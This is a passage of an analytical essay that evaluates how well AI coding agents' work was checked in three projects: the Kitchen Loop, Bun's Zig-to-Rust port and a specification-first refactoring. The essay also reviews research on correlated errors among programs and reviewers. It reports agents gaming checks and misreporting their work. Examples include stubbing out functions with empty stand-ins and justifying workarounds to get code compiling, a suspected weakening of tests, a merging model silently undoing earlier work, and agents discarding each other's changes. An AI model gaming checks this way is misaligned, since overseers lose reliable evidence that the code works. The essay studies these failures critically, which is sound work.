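Because nobody reads each change, Roy tracks trends across iterations, including the number of tests, pass rates, bugs found and canaries missed. He cites outside studies in which repeated AI edits gradually made code worse. Edge's monitor compares the five latest iterations with 20 earlier ones. A 5% fall in the factual pass rate over ten iterations triggers a warning, even if every check still passes. A separate tool looks for signs of conflicting changes, such as one pull request deleting a file that another had added.

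Five gates can act on these results:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The oracle's pass rate stays too low for three iterations in a row | The loop pauses; Roy calls this gate semi-automatic |
| The checks miss an obvious canary | Warning to the operator |
| A quality measure falls for three iterations in a row | Warning to the operator |
| More than ten pull requests are open | The loop stops starting new work until fewer than five are open |
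| Ten iterations in a row produce no changes | The loop only monitors and alerts a person |

The two fully automatic gates depend on the amount of work, not its quality. If quality declines or an obvious canary gets through, the loop continues until someone reads the warning and stops it. The regression gate does depend on quality, but it pauses the loop only after three failures. At the trading framework's average rate, about 12 more changes would merge between the first failure and the pause.

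Between iterations 112 and 127, all the remaining work on Edge required changes to the trading framework, which Edge's agents could not edit. The gate for iterations without changes fired 11 times, and the loop recommended stopping instead of inventing work. Merging resumed in iteration 128, when the obstacle disappeared. The regression gate has not had a similar test, because the oracle detected no regressions.

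### What zero detections can rule out

Roy's claim covers only regressions the oracle detected in code the loop merged, but 1,094 merges are enough to draw some conclusions.

Let q be the chance that a merged change contains a regression that the oracle would detect. If merges are independent, the chance of no detections in 1,094 merges is (1 − q)^1094. This equals 5% when q is about 0.27%, and it is lower for any higher q. So 0.27% per merge, or about three regressions in all, is a 95% upper bound on detectable regressions.

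To include the others, we need the oracle's sensitivity, s. Let r now be the share of merged changes that contain any regression. Then q = r × s, so the upper bound on r is 0.27% divided by s.

| Sensitivity s | Upper bound on r | Regressions in 1,094 merges at that rate | Number the oracle would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.29% | 3 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.55% | 6 | 3 |
| 10% | 2.7% | 30 | 27 |

Roy does not estimate s for either product, so his results cannot rule out dozens of regressions. The calculation also treats both products as having the same rate. Calculated separately, the upper bounds on q are 0.41% for the trading framework and 0.82% for Edge.

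It is unclear how thoroughly the oracle ran. Roy says in his definition of "zero regressions" that it ran after every merge. But he describes the framework's oracle as having a quick version, which tested one scenario per platform in each iteration, and a full version, which ran once a week. With about 145 merges a week, the full version would have run only about five times. Roy also mentions more than 20 merges between checkpoints.

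Running the full oracle less often mainly delays detection. A feature that breaks on Monday will still be broken when it runs on Friday, unless another change repairs the feature first. Coverage is a more serious limit. Roy reports that the tests covered about 5% of 1,800 combinations of features, platforms and actions at the start and about 50% at the end. The weekly run could not reveal a fault confined to an untested combination. A fault in code that many combinations share would be easier to catch, so covering 50% of combinations does not necessarily mean catching 50% of faults.

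Low coverage also makes it easy to mistake a regression for an ordinary bug. Suppose a change breaks an untested combination, and an agent first tries that combination ten iterations later. The agent would find the fault, but no earlier test would show that the feature had once worked. Roy says the loop found more than 200 bugs before users did. Some may have been old bugs or features that never worked, but others may have been regressions the loop had introduced.

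A product can gain serious faults while its regression count stays at zero, and it hardly matters to a user whether a fault is a regression. In iteration 93, an agent discovered that the trading framework contained made-up blockchain addresses for a major exchange. Roy does not say who wrote them. If an agent had added them along with support for the exchange, they would not count as a regression, because the feature had never worked.

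### Checks that stopped checking

Roy reports several silent failures. From iteration 53 to 74, the trading framework's demo strategies, which formed the core of its oracle, ran "blind" because the copies of the project in which the loop worked lacked an access key for Alchemy, a service that supplies blockchain data. At the framework's average rate, more than 100 changes would have merged in this period, even excluding three iterations in which a separate fault stopped all merges.

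Roy doesn't explain how the loop recorded the blind tests or why they did not trigger the regression gate. His rule for sorting failures may be part of the reason. If a test also fails on the code from before a merge, he attributes the failure to the test environment and does not count it as a regression. A missing key would make the tests fail on both old and new code. Under the rule, these failures would correctly be attributed to the environment, but the tests still couldn't detect any real regression.

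The agents eventually identified the problem themselves. They copied the key into each working copy and added a step that checks for it before the tests start. From iteration 75, the demo strategies tested the current code, including everything merged during the gap, and Roy reports that they passed in later iterations. This makes it less likely that a lasting regression in those strategies went unnoticed. It does not rule out regressions in features they did not use, or faults that appeared and disappeared during the gap.

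In iterations 55–70, agents tried new scenarios 16 times in a row without finding a bug, which Roy presents as a sign that the product had matured. He does not discuss the fact that the entire streak falls within the blind period. The streak came from the Ideate phase, in which agents try the product as customers, while the blind tests belonged to the Regress phase. Roy does not say whether the missing key affected both phases, so the overlap does not show that the streak was false. But during those 16 iterations, the Regress tests could not confirm that existing features still worked.

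There is better evidence that bugs remained despite the streak. In iteration 72, the loop shifted from trying more combinations to testing existing ones in greater depth. Over the next 20 or so iterations, agents found the wrong token price and the made-up addresses. They also found that the framework lacked an entry for a widely used token, so every strategy that used it on one blockchain would fail. When the framework did not know how many decimal places a token had, it assumed 18 without warning, which could produce wrong balances. Almanak now promises in its documentation not to replace missing measurements with zeros or unrequested default values.

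On Edge, the local copy of the main code fell out of date, so for at least five iterations the checks ran on an old version of the product, without the merged fixes. The agents found this problem too, and between iterations 128 and 135 they added a step to detect it. Roy reports pass rates of 100% for those iterations but doesn't say exactly when the checks used the old version, so some of those passes may be for outdated code.

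Another problem with Edge's pass rates was that a detector that published nothing could not lower them, because they measured the share of published signals that were correct. Early on, a rule against repeated signals kept at least 33 detectors, or about 75% of the total, out of the quality tests. Another detector appeared in the settings but had never been connected, and produced nothing. By the end, the loop was skipping 18 detectors that it had listed as not working. Skipping broken detectors saves time, but a perfect pass rate then covers only the signals from the remaining detectors.

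An agent can also raise the number of signals by relaxing the definition of a useful one. Edge's detector for arbitrage (profiting from price differences between markets) had found no opportunities in two runs, and an agent then lowered its minimum profit from 1% to 0.1%. Roy sensibly explains that real price differences were usually too small to meet the old threshold. But whether customers want to hear about a 0.1% profit is a judgement about the product. The factual checks can confirm that a price difference exists, and they would pass with either threshold.

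Merging caused the silent failure that most directly contradicts a record of zero regressions. When two changes edited the same lines, an AI model combined them. Roy says the model sometimes undid earlier work without warning, and "a human" had to "notice the regression and revert". This was the most common reason for a person to step in.

Yet Roy's safety table lists zero regressions shipped to the main code. Perhaps people caught these cases of lost work before they reached it, or the table counts only what the oracle detected. He does not say which, or how many cases there were. Either way, a person, not the automated checks, protected the earlier work. If only some of the lost work was noticeable, there may have been other cases that nobody saw.

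### The limits Roy sets

People did not approve individual changes in the experiment, but they still worked on the project. Once the loop was running smoothly, they spent about 30–60 minutes a week on it, mainly writing specifications and choosing priorities. They spent more when its infrastructure broke down. Roy also leaves the decision to move code into production to human judgement.

Roy would not use the loop where the right result is hard to observe, where success is a matter of taste, or where nobody can list what the product should do. He also excludes safety-critical work that lacks strong outside checks and whose failures cannot be undone. Trading software comes close to that last category because blockchain transactions are generally irreversible. The loop avoided this risk by testing on local copies of blockchains, without access to customers' money. Roy therefore has no results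 from real transactions, in which other traders may react and prices may move before a trade goes through.

Roy's quality measures mostly concern whether features work. He describes automatic monitoring of speed, security and fairness as an unsolved problem. The finding of no detected regressions therefore doesn't rule out a change that makes the framework slower or easier to attack, unless that change also makes a functional test fail.

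Even what a product supports can be hard to establish. Roy counts 14 blockchains and more than 30 protocols, while Almanak lists 12 blockchains and 20 protocols and services on the public page for version 2.14.0. The page may be out of date or incomplete. But such a list determines what the loop tests, so someone has to make sure it is right. In its newer documentation, Almanak says it generates the list of supported services from the same declarations that determine what the software accepts.

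All of these results come from Roy's own account, and both products come from one company in one industry. He argues that anyone with the oracle and the project's history could reproduce his measurement. The code for the loop and the trading framework is public, so this should be possible for the framework's 728 merges. But the same oracle would again miss any regressions it missed the first time. Tracing later bug reports and reverts to the merges that caused them would be more informative, as would planting known regressions in the framework and counting how many the oracle catches. If it caught 95 of 100 realistic ones, the upper bound on regressions of that kind in the framework would be about 0.4% per merge. If it caught 10, the bound would be about 4%.

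## Bun's translation to Rust: an existing test suite as the reference

In May 2026, agents translated Bun into the programming language Rust. Most of the tests the translation had to pass already existed, whereas agents in the Kitchen Loop wrote many of the tests used to check their own work. Bun is a JavaScript runtime, a program that runs code written in JavaScript, the main language of the web. It also installs packages, runs tests and bundles code for release, and people download it over 22 million times a month.

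Jarred Sumner created Bun in Zig, a language in which the programmer decides when to release each piece of memory. Forgetting to release memory causes a leak, and using memory after it has been released, a fault called use-after-free, can crash the program or corrupt data. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents under Sumner's supervision translated 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, into Rust in 11 days. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

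Sumner has a conflict of interest. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and the agents ran on a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. But the code is public, and outsiders have examined parts of it.

### From three files to 1,448

Sumner first talked with an agent for three hours about how to express Bun's common Zig patterns in Rust, and the agent summarized the results in a porting guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of memory must last and recorded it in a table, which reviewing agents checked. Sumner read both the guide and the table. He wanted a literal translation with the same structure as the original, so that behaviour would change as little as possible and people who knew the Zig code could still follow the Rust version.

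He then tried the method on three of the 1,448 Zig files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others checked it for differences from the original and violations of the guide, and a fourth applied their corrections. He used much the same arrangement for the rest of the project, with up to about 64 agents working at once.

Sumner calls the reviewers "adversarial" because their only job was to find reasons the code was wrong. They did not see the writing agent's reasoning. In one case, an agent wrote code that asked a library to close a connection to another process. The library finishes closing slightly later, but the Rust code released the connection's memory at once, so the library would have used released memory and then released it again. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer caught the fault from the changed lines alone. Sumner shows three such catches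 but does not report how many faults the reviewers missed. The reviewers ran on the same model as the writing agents, so they may have overlooked some of the same faults.

When the agents made a mistake, Sumner usually changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Two minutes into the full run, agents sharing one copy of the project began running commands that hid or discarded each other's work, so he banned those commands. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, agents replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours. With 64 agents, the same mistake can spread through hundreds of files, so changing the instructions does more good than a single repair, provided someone notices the mistake.

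After the first translation, none of the code worked. Agents sorted it into about 100 separately compiled parts, and the compiler then reported about 16,000 errors. The agents worked through these part by part, again with two reviewers for each set of fixes. The compiler checks Rust's rules exactly, and agents cannot override its results. But an empty placeholder also compiles, so the compiler could not show that Bun still worked correctly.

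After getting simple commands to run, the agents worked through the failing tests in Bun's existing test suite. Two days after the first run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. On 14 May, every test passed on all six platforms, and Sumner merged the port after checking by hand that the system was running the tests and not skipping them. Such a check would have exposed the Kitchen Loop's blind tests.

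### Why this was a favourable case

On Debian Linux, the suite made 1,386,826 assertion checks in 60,624 tests, counting an assertion inside a loop each time it ran. In *Analysis of changes in the Bun codebase after the rewrite*, kant2002 searched the code for test definitions and found 18,610, but noted that the true number is probably several thousand higher. The suite is still very large, although its size doesn't show how well it detects bugs.

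The tests had other advantages. Most of them existed before the port, so an agent that misread the Zig code could not write the same mistake into the expected results. They are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and use Bun from the outside, so the same test can run against both the Zig and Rust versions. The port was meant to change as little behaviour as possible, so the old behaviour was nearly always correct. An agent adding discount codes to a web shop has none of these advantages, because no earlier version of the shop calculates a discount.

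In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely lists the conditions for repeating the project elsewhere, including an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well. Willison (2026) quotes Paul Dix, who is more optimistic. Dix thinks the existence of an oracle should not diminish the achievement, because agents can refine complex software until it works if people build a system to verify it. He may be right, but Bun's developers had been building their verification system for years before the port began.

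The agents could also have used the old program as a reference directly, by running both versions on the same inputs, but apparently they did not. michaellady (2026), in *How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust*, examined the project's instructions to its agents and found that they relied on the existing tests without comparing the two programs' behaviour. The agents did compare the two versions' source code, but by reading it. (AI agents did much of the research for this analysis, and michaellady has already corrected one significant error in it, so its details deserve some caution.)

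### What the engineer read

For most of the 11 days, Sumner monitored the agents' output for problems. He checked that the reviewers were catching real differences and enforcing the guide, and he says he read "a lot of the code" with the Zig and Rust versions side by side. He can't have read it all, because the merge added 1,009,272 lines, and reading them in 11 days would mean about 64 lines a minute, day and night.

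No other person approved the change. Liu notes in *My Thoughts on Bun's Rust Rewrite* that two bots had approved the pull request, but the only human reviewer Sumner asked had not yet responded. Liu argues that tests cover known behaviour on known paths, and can miss faults that appear only under heavy load or when several things happen at once. Some of Bun's design rules may also be unwritten and known only to its developers, like the web shop's rule about gift cards. Sumner is the person most likely to know those rules, so his partial reading is more valuable than a stranger's, but it also makes Bun weaker evidence for working without human oversight.

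### Did the agents change the tests?

An agent can make a failing test pass by weakening the test. xiphias2, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, claimed that this had happened in the port. Sumner replied that the merge had deleted no test files, disabled no existing tests and removed no assertions from them. It changed 28 test files, adding 1,312 lines and removing 141, and most of the added lines were new tests. Five of the new tests were switched off because they recorded known bugs in the port that nobody had fixed yet, so Sumner knew when he merged that the port could pass the whole suite and still have bugs.

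The available evidence is consistent with his statement but does not fully confirm it. One commenter objected to a pause that the port seemed to have added to a test, but others replied that the pause was probably in the original. Another commenter looked at some of the changes and found that most were minor, such as different time limits. According to michaellady, a commit shortly before the merge was titled "revert non-additive test changes", which suggests that someone had altered existing tests during the project and then restored them. None of these people reports checking all 28 files.

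The statement also allows a test to change without losing an assertion. One existing test gave Bun's parser for TOML, a format for configuration files, 25,000 nested tables and passed only if the parser returned an error message instead of crashing. The Rust version used less memory per level, so it read the whole file and failed the test. The merged test uses 200,000 levels. This change seems reasonable, since a parser that handles deeper nesting is no worse. But it fitted the test to the new program, and somebody had to decide that it was harmless.

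### Nineteen known regressions

After the merge, the port went first into preview builds of Bun, and from 17 June into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs on Bun. Sumner reports that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that "barely anyone noticed" otherwise. Willison searched his installed copy of Claude Code and found the new version number and the names of 563 Rust files. The company Prisma tested a preview in its cloud service and found that the Rust version fixed memory leaks and a problem with reconnecting after a pause. The port reached a stable release of Bun on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge.

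By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions from the port, all since fixed, or about one for every 28,000 lines of Zig. The count is a minimum, because it includes only faults noticed before most users had the new version. The four he explains all got past the reviewing agents and the full test suite.

The first fault was in hot reloading, which updates a running web page when a developer edits its code. The Zig code updated a list inside an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true, and Zig ran that line in every build. The Rust equivalent, `debug_assert!`, is left out of the builds that users receive, so the list was not updated in those builds. The two lines look almost identical, so a reviewer who did not know this difference would not find the fault by comparing them. An automatic rule against changing data inside `debug_assert!` would have caught it, as would a test of hot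 reloading on the release build.

Another regression made Bun crash on certain text with an odd number of bytes. The text's format uses two bytes per unit, and the old version ignored a leftover byte at the end. Running both versions on random data of every length would have exposed the difference. Running only the new version on random data could also have exposed the fault, because it caused a crash.

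The third came from an unfinished piece of translation. Bun keeps a list of long filenames, and an agent had set the size of the list's overflow blocks to 64 instead of 2,048, with a comment calling the number a stand-in. This cut the capacity from 8.4 million filenames to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. It also exposed an old off-by-one error that the agents had copied from the Zig code. An automatic comparison of the constants in the two versions would have caught the wrong size, and so would a test with 300,000 filenames. The agents had a standard marker for unfinished work, and michaellady found none left in the merged code, but this stand-in did not use the marker.

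The last bug was cosmetic. When Bun listed packages to update, it printed a stray "r" after each name, so "oxfmt" became "oxfmtr". A test that only checked whether the right packages were updated would still pass, but comparing the exact text printed by the two versions would have revealed the extra letter.

Running both versions on the same inputs would have exposed all four faults, provided those inputs reached the faulty cases. The comparison would also have raised false alarms wherever the port fixed an old fault. Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes. In one, each call to Bun's bundler leaked about 3 MB, so memory use reached 6,745 MB after 2,000 builds of a test project, compared with 609 MB in Rust.

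Other faults emerged within two days of the merge. From the titles of 22 later commits, michaellady classed five as repairs of defects:

| Fault | Check that could have caught it |
|---|---|
| A crash when a background worker shut down | Starting and stopping many workers with memory checks on |
| Wrong handling of slashes in some package imports | Comparing how both versions resolve the same imports |
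| Rejection of certain characters in a setting before Bun could interpret them | Giving both versions the same settings |
| An incomplete change of name from "h3" to "http3" | Searching for the old name, and testing through the public one |
| Failure to load a library packed inside a compiled program | Building such a program and running it |

### Memory faults that Rust allows

Rust's compiler can check memory use only outside blocks marked `unsafe`. Inside them, the programmer may do things the compiler can't verify, such as using a memory address from a C++ library. In July, about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust were in such blocks. Most blocks were a single line, and Sumner expects their number to fall as the team moves away from the literal translation. Prisma got good results but says that the unsafe code still needs auditing and that people need to review the translated code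 in manageable pieces.

A literal translation can even create memory faults. While a Rust function holds a "mutable reference" to some data, the compiler assumes that nothing else will access that data, so it may read a value once and reuse it. But a function in Bun may call a user's JavaScript halfway through, and that JavaScript might close the connection the function is working on. When the function resumes, it may reuse the old value and treat the connection as still open.

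Before the merge, agents searched for code that broke this promise and found 277 suspicious places. According to michaellady, they then examined the compiled machine code and confirmed that it was wrong in 23 cases. They changed the program that generates much of the code connecting Bun to JavaScript so that it leaves the promise out of most such functions, and they repaired other cases one by one. Two days after the merge, michaellady found that one of the 23 still lacked the repair that similar functions had received.

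The test suite was not enough to reveal these faults, since they depend on the compiler's choices and on exactly when JavaScript runs. Miri, which runs Rust code and checks whether it obeys the language's memory rules, is better suited to finding them. According to *2026 W20* (2026), a digest of changes to Bun, the team started running Miri on selected parts of the code in the week of the merge and fixed a serious fault of this kind as part of the same work. If the merge gate had included Miri, it could have caught that fault earlier.

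Bun's developers also patched 36 security problems that an attacker might be able to reach. It isn't clear how many came from the port and how many from the old code. The developers left out three automatic fixes that were wrong. One would have introduced a use-after-free, another would have stored a reference to data that might not last long enough, and the third did not fix the problem it was meant to fix. Agents that are useful for finding faults can therefore add new ones when they repair them, so a repair needs the same checks as any other change.

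### Fuzzing

Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Bun's developers already fuzzed its JavaScript functions before the port to Rust. After the port, they added continuous fuzzing of all of Bun's parsers, which read formats such as JavaScript, CSS and TOML. This fuzzer is coverage-guided, which means it favours inputs that reach code earlier inputs did not, and builds new inputs from them.

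By July, the fuzzer had run the parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 pull requests. When the fuzzer finds a bug, an agent writes a fix and a test that reproduces the bug, and a person reviews both. Fuzzing therefore adds tests to the suite for cases nobody had thought to test.

The fuzzer normally detects only crashes, hangs and violations of memory rules. It could find a crash like the one on odd-length data if it covered that function, but it would miss the stray "r". Developers can also detect wrong answers by running the old version on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. This works best immediately after a port, because as the new version gains features and fixes, more of the differences are intentional and someone has to separate them from the faults.

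Bun can also use tests from Node.js, the older JavaScript runtime whose behaviour it aims to match. In the release notes for *Bun 1.4* (2026), Sumner and four colleagues report adding 1,517 tests from Node's own suite, which now run on every change. Node is still in development, unlike the old Zig version of Bun, so it remains a useful reference for new features that both runtimes share.

### When the program keeps growing

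Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini tried a harder task in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026). Sixteen agents wrote a C compiler of about 100,000 lines that could build the core of the Linux operating system. They had no old version to translate, but they had GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference. Carlini's test program compiled most of Linux's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the result failed to run, the fault was probably in the files the new compiler had handled, and trying other mixtures narrowed down which ones.

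GCC worked well for locating faults, but it did not stop the agents from causing regressions, and late in the project new features often broke old ones. Carlini added automatic tests with stricter rules to keep such changes out. He found that new features and fixes still frequently broke existing ones as the compiler approached the limits of what the model could do. A reference program protects existing behaviour only if the comparison runs on every change, covers the behaviour at risk and can block the merge.

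Ordinary development carries the same risk for Bun. *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), released on 4 September, fixed 202 issues but introduced a regression in the bundler. The bundler could give two variables in the same block of code the same name, and programs that used Elysia, a popular web framework, then failed to load. Bun fixed this in version 1.4.2. According to kant2002, Bun's test suite already included Elysia's own tests, but a framework's tests can run without bundling it first. A test that bundled a small Elysia program and started the result would have caught the fault.

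## A 189-file refactoring checked only against a written specification

Bun's agents could test their translation against existing behaviour. New behaviour often has no such reference, so someone has to write down what the program should do. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) describes a large change of this kind. A coding agent wrote a specification, wrote code to match it, and checked the code against the specification 17 times. No person read the code, and nobody ran the program until the checking had finished.

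The program is itself a coding agent that works inside the VS Code editor. It had 717,725 lines of code in 3,648 files, and Abenhaïm is its only developer.

### A panel that had to stay open

When a user sends the program a request, a panel opens and shows the model's answer as it arrives. Much of the program relied on this panel staying open until the answer was complete, and closing it ended the request. A memory fault sometimes turned the panel grey, and the user then had to either wait without seeing anything or close the panel and lose the work.

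Abenhaïm wanted the request to continue after the panel closed. A user who reopened the panel should see exactly what they would have seen if it had stayed open, followed by the rest of the answer.

The hard part is timing. Suppose the model has written 400 words when the user reopens the panel, and it writes ten more while the panel redraws the first 400. Those ten words go missing if the panel connects to the live answer too late, and may appear twice if it connects too early. The old assumption also affected how the program managed memory, restored saved sessions and ordered events, and Abenhaïm thought removing it would normally require a rewrite.

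### Five phases

AICode, the agent that did the work, comes from Abenhaïm's own company and ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each refining or verifying pass used a fresh session.

| Phase | What the agent did | What it compared its work with | What Abenhaïm did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideate | Analysed the request | The existing code | Confirmed the scope |
| Specify | Wrote a specification | Nothing | Skimmed it |
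| Refine (14 passes) | Corrected the specification | The existing code | Started another pass or froze the text |
| Code | Wrote the changes | The frozen specification | Accepted them unread |
| Verify (17 passes) | Corrected the code | The frozen specification | Started another pass or stopped |

The first specification covered 110 files. The refining passes averaged 35 minutes each, and the agent kept finding parts of the program that were missing from the specification. It made about 85 corrections and expanded the specification to cover 160 files. Some records were lost, so 25 of the 85 corrections are estimates. On the 14th pass, the agent found nothing to correct, and Abenhaïm froze the 55-page specification.

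The agent at first declined to write the code, because a partial change would have left the program broken. It proposed ten steps, Abenhaïm asked for three, and the coding took less than two and a half hours. Another session fixed compiler errors and failing unit tests. The 17 verifying passes then made 116 corrections. The project took three days and cost $2,430 in model use.

The final change touched 189 files. When Abenhaïm ran the program for the first time, it behaved as specified, and he has seen no bug in about thirty sessions since. Besides the specification, the project's existing unit tests protected the old behaviour, and they showed no regression. For the new behaviour, the only other automated check was a set of tests written by the same agent.

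### What thirty sessions can show

The calculation used for the Kitchen Loop's merges gives a 95% upper bound of about 10% on the chance that a session reveals a bug, assuming the sessions were independent and Abenhaïm would have noticed one. This is useful evidence that the program basically works, but much weaker evidence that it has no rare timing faults. A fault that loses a few words in 1% of panel reopenings would have a 74% chance of not appearing in thirty reopenings, and Abenhaïm does not say how often he reopened a panel.

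Abenhaïm acknowledges the study's other limits. It covered one task in one program with one operator, and nobody tried the same task with another method. He designed the tool, did the work and reported the result himself. The code is closed, so outsiders cannot repeat the change, although they can download the program and read more than 1,500 pages of session logs, mostly in French. He also warns that a weaker model might not do as well.

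AICode's standing instructions may matter as much as the model. They run to about 250,000 characters and include hundreds of rules that Abenhaïm added after earlier failures. Another team could copy the five phases but would not have those rules. He suggests that an independent operator try the method on public code, which would be a much better test than further use of his own program.

### Two passes without a finding

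Abenhaïm stopped verifying when two passes in a row found nothing. The 17 passes made the following numbers of corrections:

10, 12, 9, 21, 2, 7, 8, 13, 6, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 10, 0, 0.

The counts did not fall steadily, as they would have if every pass had found the same share of the remaining defects and the corrections had added no new ones. The fifth pass found only two defects, but the next three found 28. Later, five passes made three or four corrections each before one made ten. A low count was therefore poor evidence that the code was nearly free of defects.

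A count of zero is better evidence than a count of two, but how much better depends on how hard the remaining defects are to find. If one pass has probability c of finding a particular defect, two independent passes both miss it with probability (1 − c)². That is 25% if c is 50%, 64% if c is 20%, and 90% if c is 5%.

The ten defects found in pass 15 suggest that some values of c were low. The previous 14 passes had missed any that dated from the original coding. A defect with c = 20% would go undetected through 14 passes only about 4% of the time, so the defects that last this long are mostly ones a pass rarely finds. Alternatively, the agent may have created some of the ten while correcting other defects. In that case the two passes that found nothing are more reassuring, because they came after the last corrections. Tracing each of the ten through the published logs could settle this.

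*Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar loop, which ended after a single clean pass in its ninth round. The paper recommends requiring two clean passes in future, since a model's findings vary from run to run and one clean pass may be luck. Abenhaïm's code met that standard, but he froze his specification after only one clean pass, which came straight after a pass with eight corrections. The log of that clean pass is two pages long, while the log of the final clean pass over the code is 21 pages long. Length is a crude measure of effort, but a second check of the specification would have taken little work.

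Extra passes help only if a later session has a fair chance of finding defects that an earlier one missed. Suppose the code contains 100 defects and the first pass finds 80. If each pass has an 80% chance of finding any remaining defect, the next three passes find about 16, 3 and 1, leaving almost none. But if the model can't recognise the other 20, the next two passes find nothing and the loop stops with those 20 still in the code. Blind spots shared between sessions therefore make the loop finish sooner and look more successful.

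Abenhaïm's sessions were not that uniform, because later passes kept finding problems. But when two sessions of one model find no problems, that is much weaker evidence than when two reviewers with unrelated weaknesses find none.

### Independent authors, shared mistakes

Even people who work separately make some of the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the idea of making software reliable by having several teams write the same program, running all the versions, and taking the majority answer. This works best if the versions fail independently.

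Researchers asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the task with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared their answers with those of a trusted version.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), independent failures would have produced only about 127 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

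One shared mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. The points do if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson thought the students had misunderstood the geometry. The specification was not the cause, because they had already corrected its ambiguities after an earlier experiment.

About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If that also holds for repeated audits, the defects left after 17 passes would mostly be the kind the auditing model tends to miss.

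Some supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Forty years later, programs written by coding agents show much the same pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to agents from several companies, then ran a million inputs through the 48 programs that passed the 200-case entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

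Many of the agents made the same mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several companies' agents.

Majority voting still helped, even though the programs were not fully independent. Groups of three programs failed on 131 inputs on average, compared with 387 for single programs, but the worst groups failed on 419.

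A fresh session of the same model provides less independence than this. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, collected solutions to 224 programming problems from 12 models. When five solutions came from one model, voting achieved only 24% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Using solutions from different models raised this to 44%, while changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, and reopening a half-finished answer involves many edge cases.

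The overlap found among authors in these experiments also affects judges. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied multiple-choice answers from 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. When one model marked another's answers, it accepted the wrong answers that it would have given itself. More accurate models had more similar errors, even if they came from different companies, which is a reason for caution about cross-company review like that used in the Kitchen Loop.

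### Departures from the specification

Abenhaïm answers the objection that the agent was checking its own work. The agent compared the code with a specification that existed before the code and that it could not change to match the code. He says the separation lies "in that referent, not in the identity of the reviewer". He cites research in which models failed to improve their own answers when they had nothing external to compare them with.

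This works well for one class of error, code that departs from the specification. If the specification requires a stop button to appear only while the panel is closed, and the button is always visible, an agent in a fresh session can detect the contradiction. The 116 corrections suggest that the agent found many such departures. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that models tend to criticise correct code when they compare it with requirements, so some of the corrections may have been unnecessary.

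But a fixed reference doesn't guarantee that the model will detect a departure from it. Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026), in *Articulate but Wrong*, had 11 models convert short programs from Python 2 to Python 3. In a separate call, each model received the old code and its own new code, without being told who had written the new code, and judged whether the two behaved the same. The behaviour had changed in 262 cases, and the models judged it unchanged in 83 of them (32%).

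Most of the errors the models missed involved division. In Python 2, dividing 5 by 2 gives 2, while in Python 3 it gives 2.5. One model explained that the two languages divide differently, but still concluded that the result would be the same because the code used the same symbol. Five models noticed every change of this kind in their own work, and one noticed none. GPT-5.6 Sol was not among the models tested, so Abenhaïm would have to measure separately how many departures his agent missed.

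Self-review can also improve code. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave models 116 programming problems and then asked for a review of the solutions without running the code. When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own solutions, it repaired 21 and broke 6, raising the share of correct solutions from 72% to 84%. Claude Opus 4.7 started at 91% and stayed there, repairing 3 solutions and breaking 3. As the code gets better, a review has fewer faults to repair and more working code to damage. The same could have happened in the refactoring's later verifying passes.

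A different model might have found more errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text. Two fresh reviews by the model that had written the code and text found 43% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another found 57%. The second model may have been a better reviewer, and Song could not verify all the records for the first. Still, the 43% result is sobering. Abenhaïm's sessions probably did better because they had a detailed specification to check against, which Song's did not, but nobody tested this by planting errors in the refactored code.

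### Errors in the specification

If the specification is wrong, code that follows it faithfully will pass every audit. For example, if it left out a rule like the web shop's gift card rule, seventeen audit passes could correctly report no mismatches between the code and the specification.

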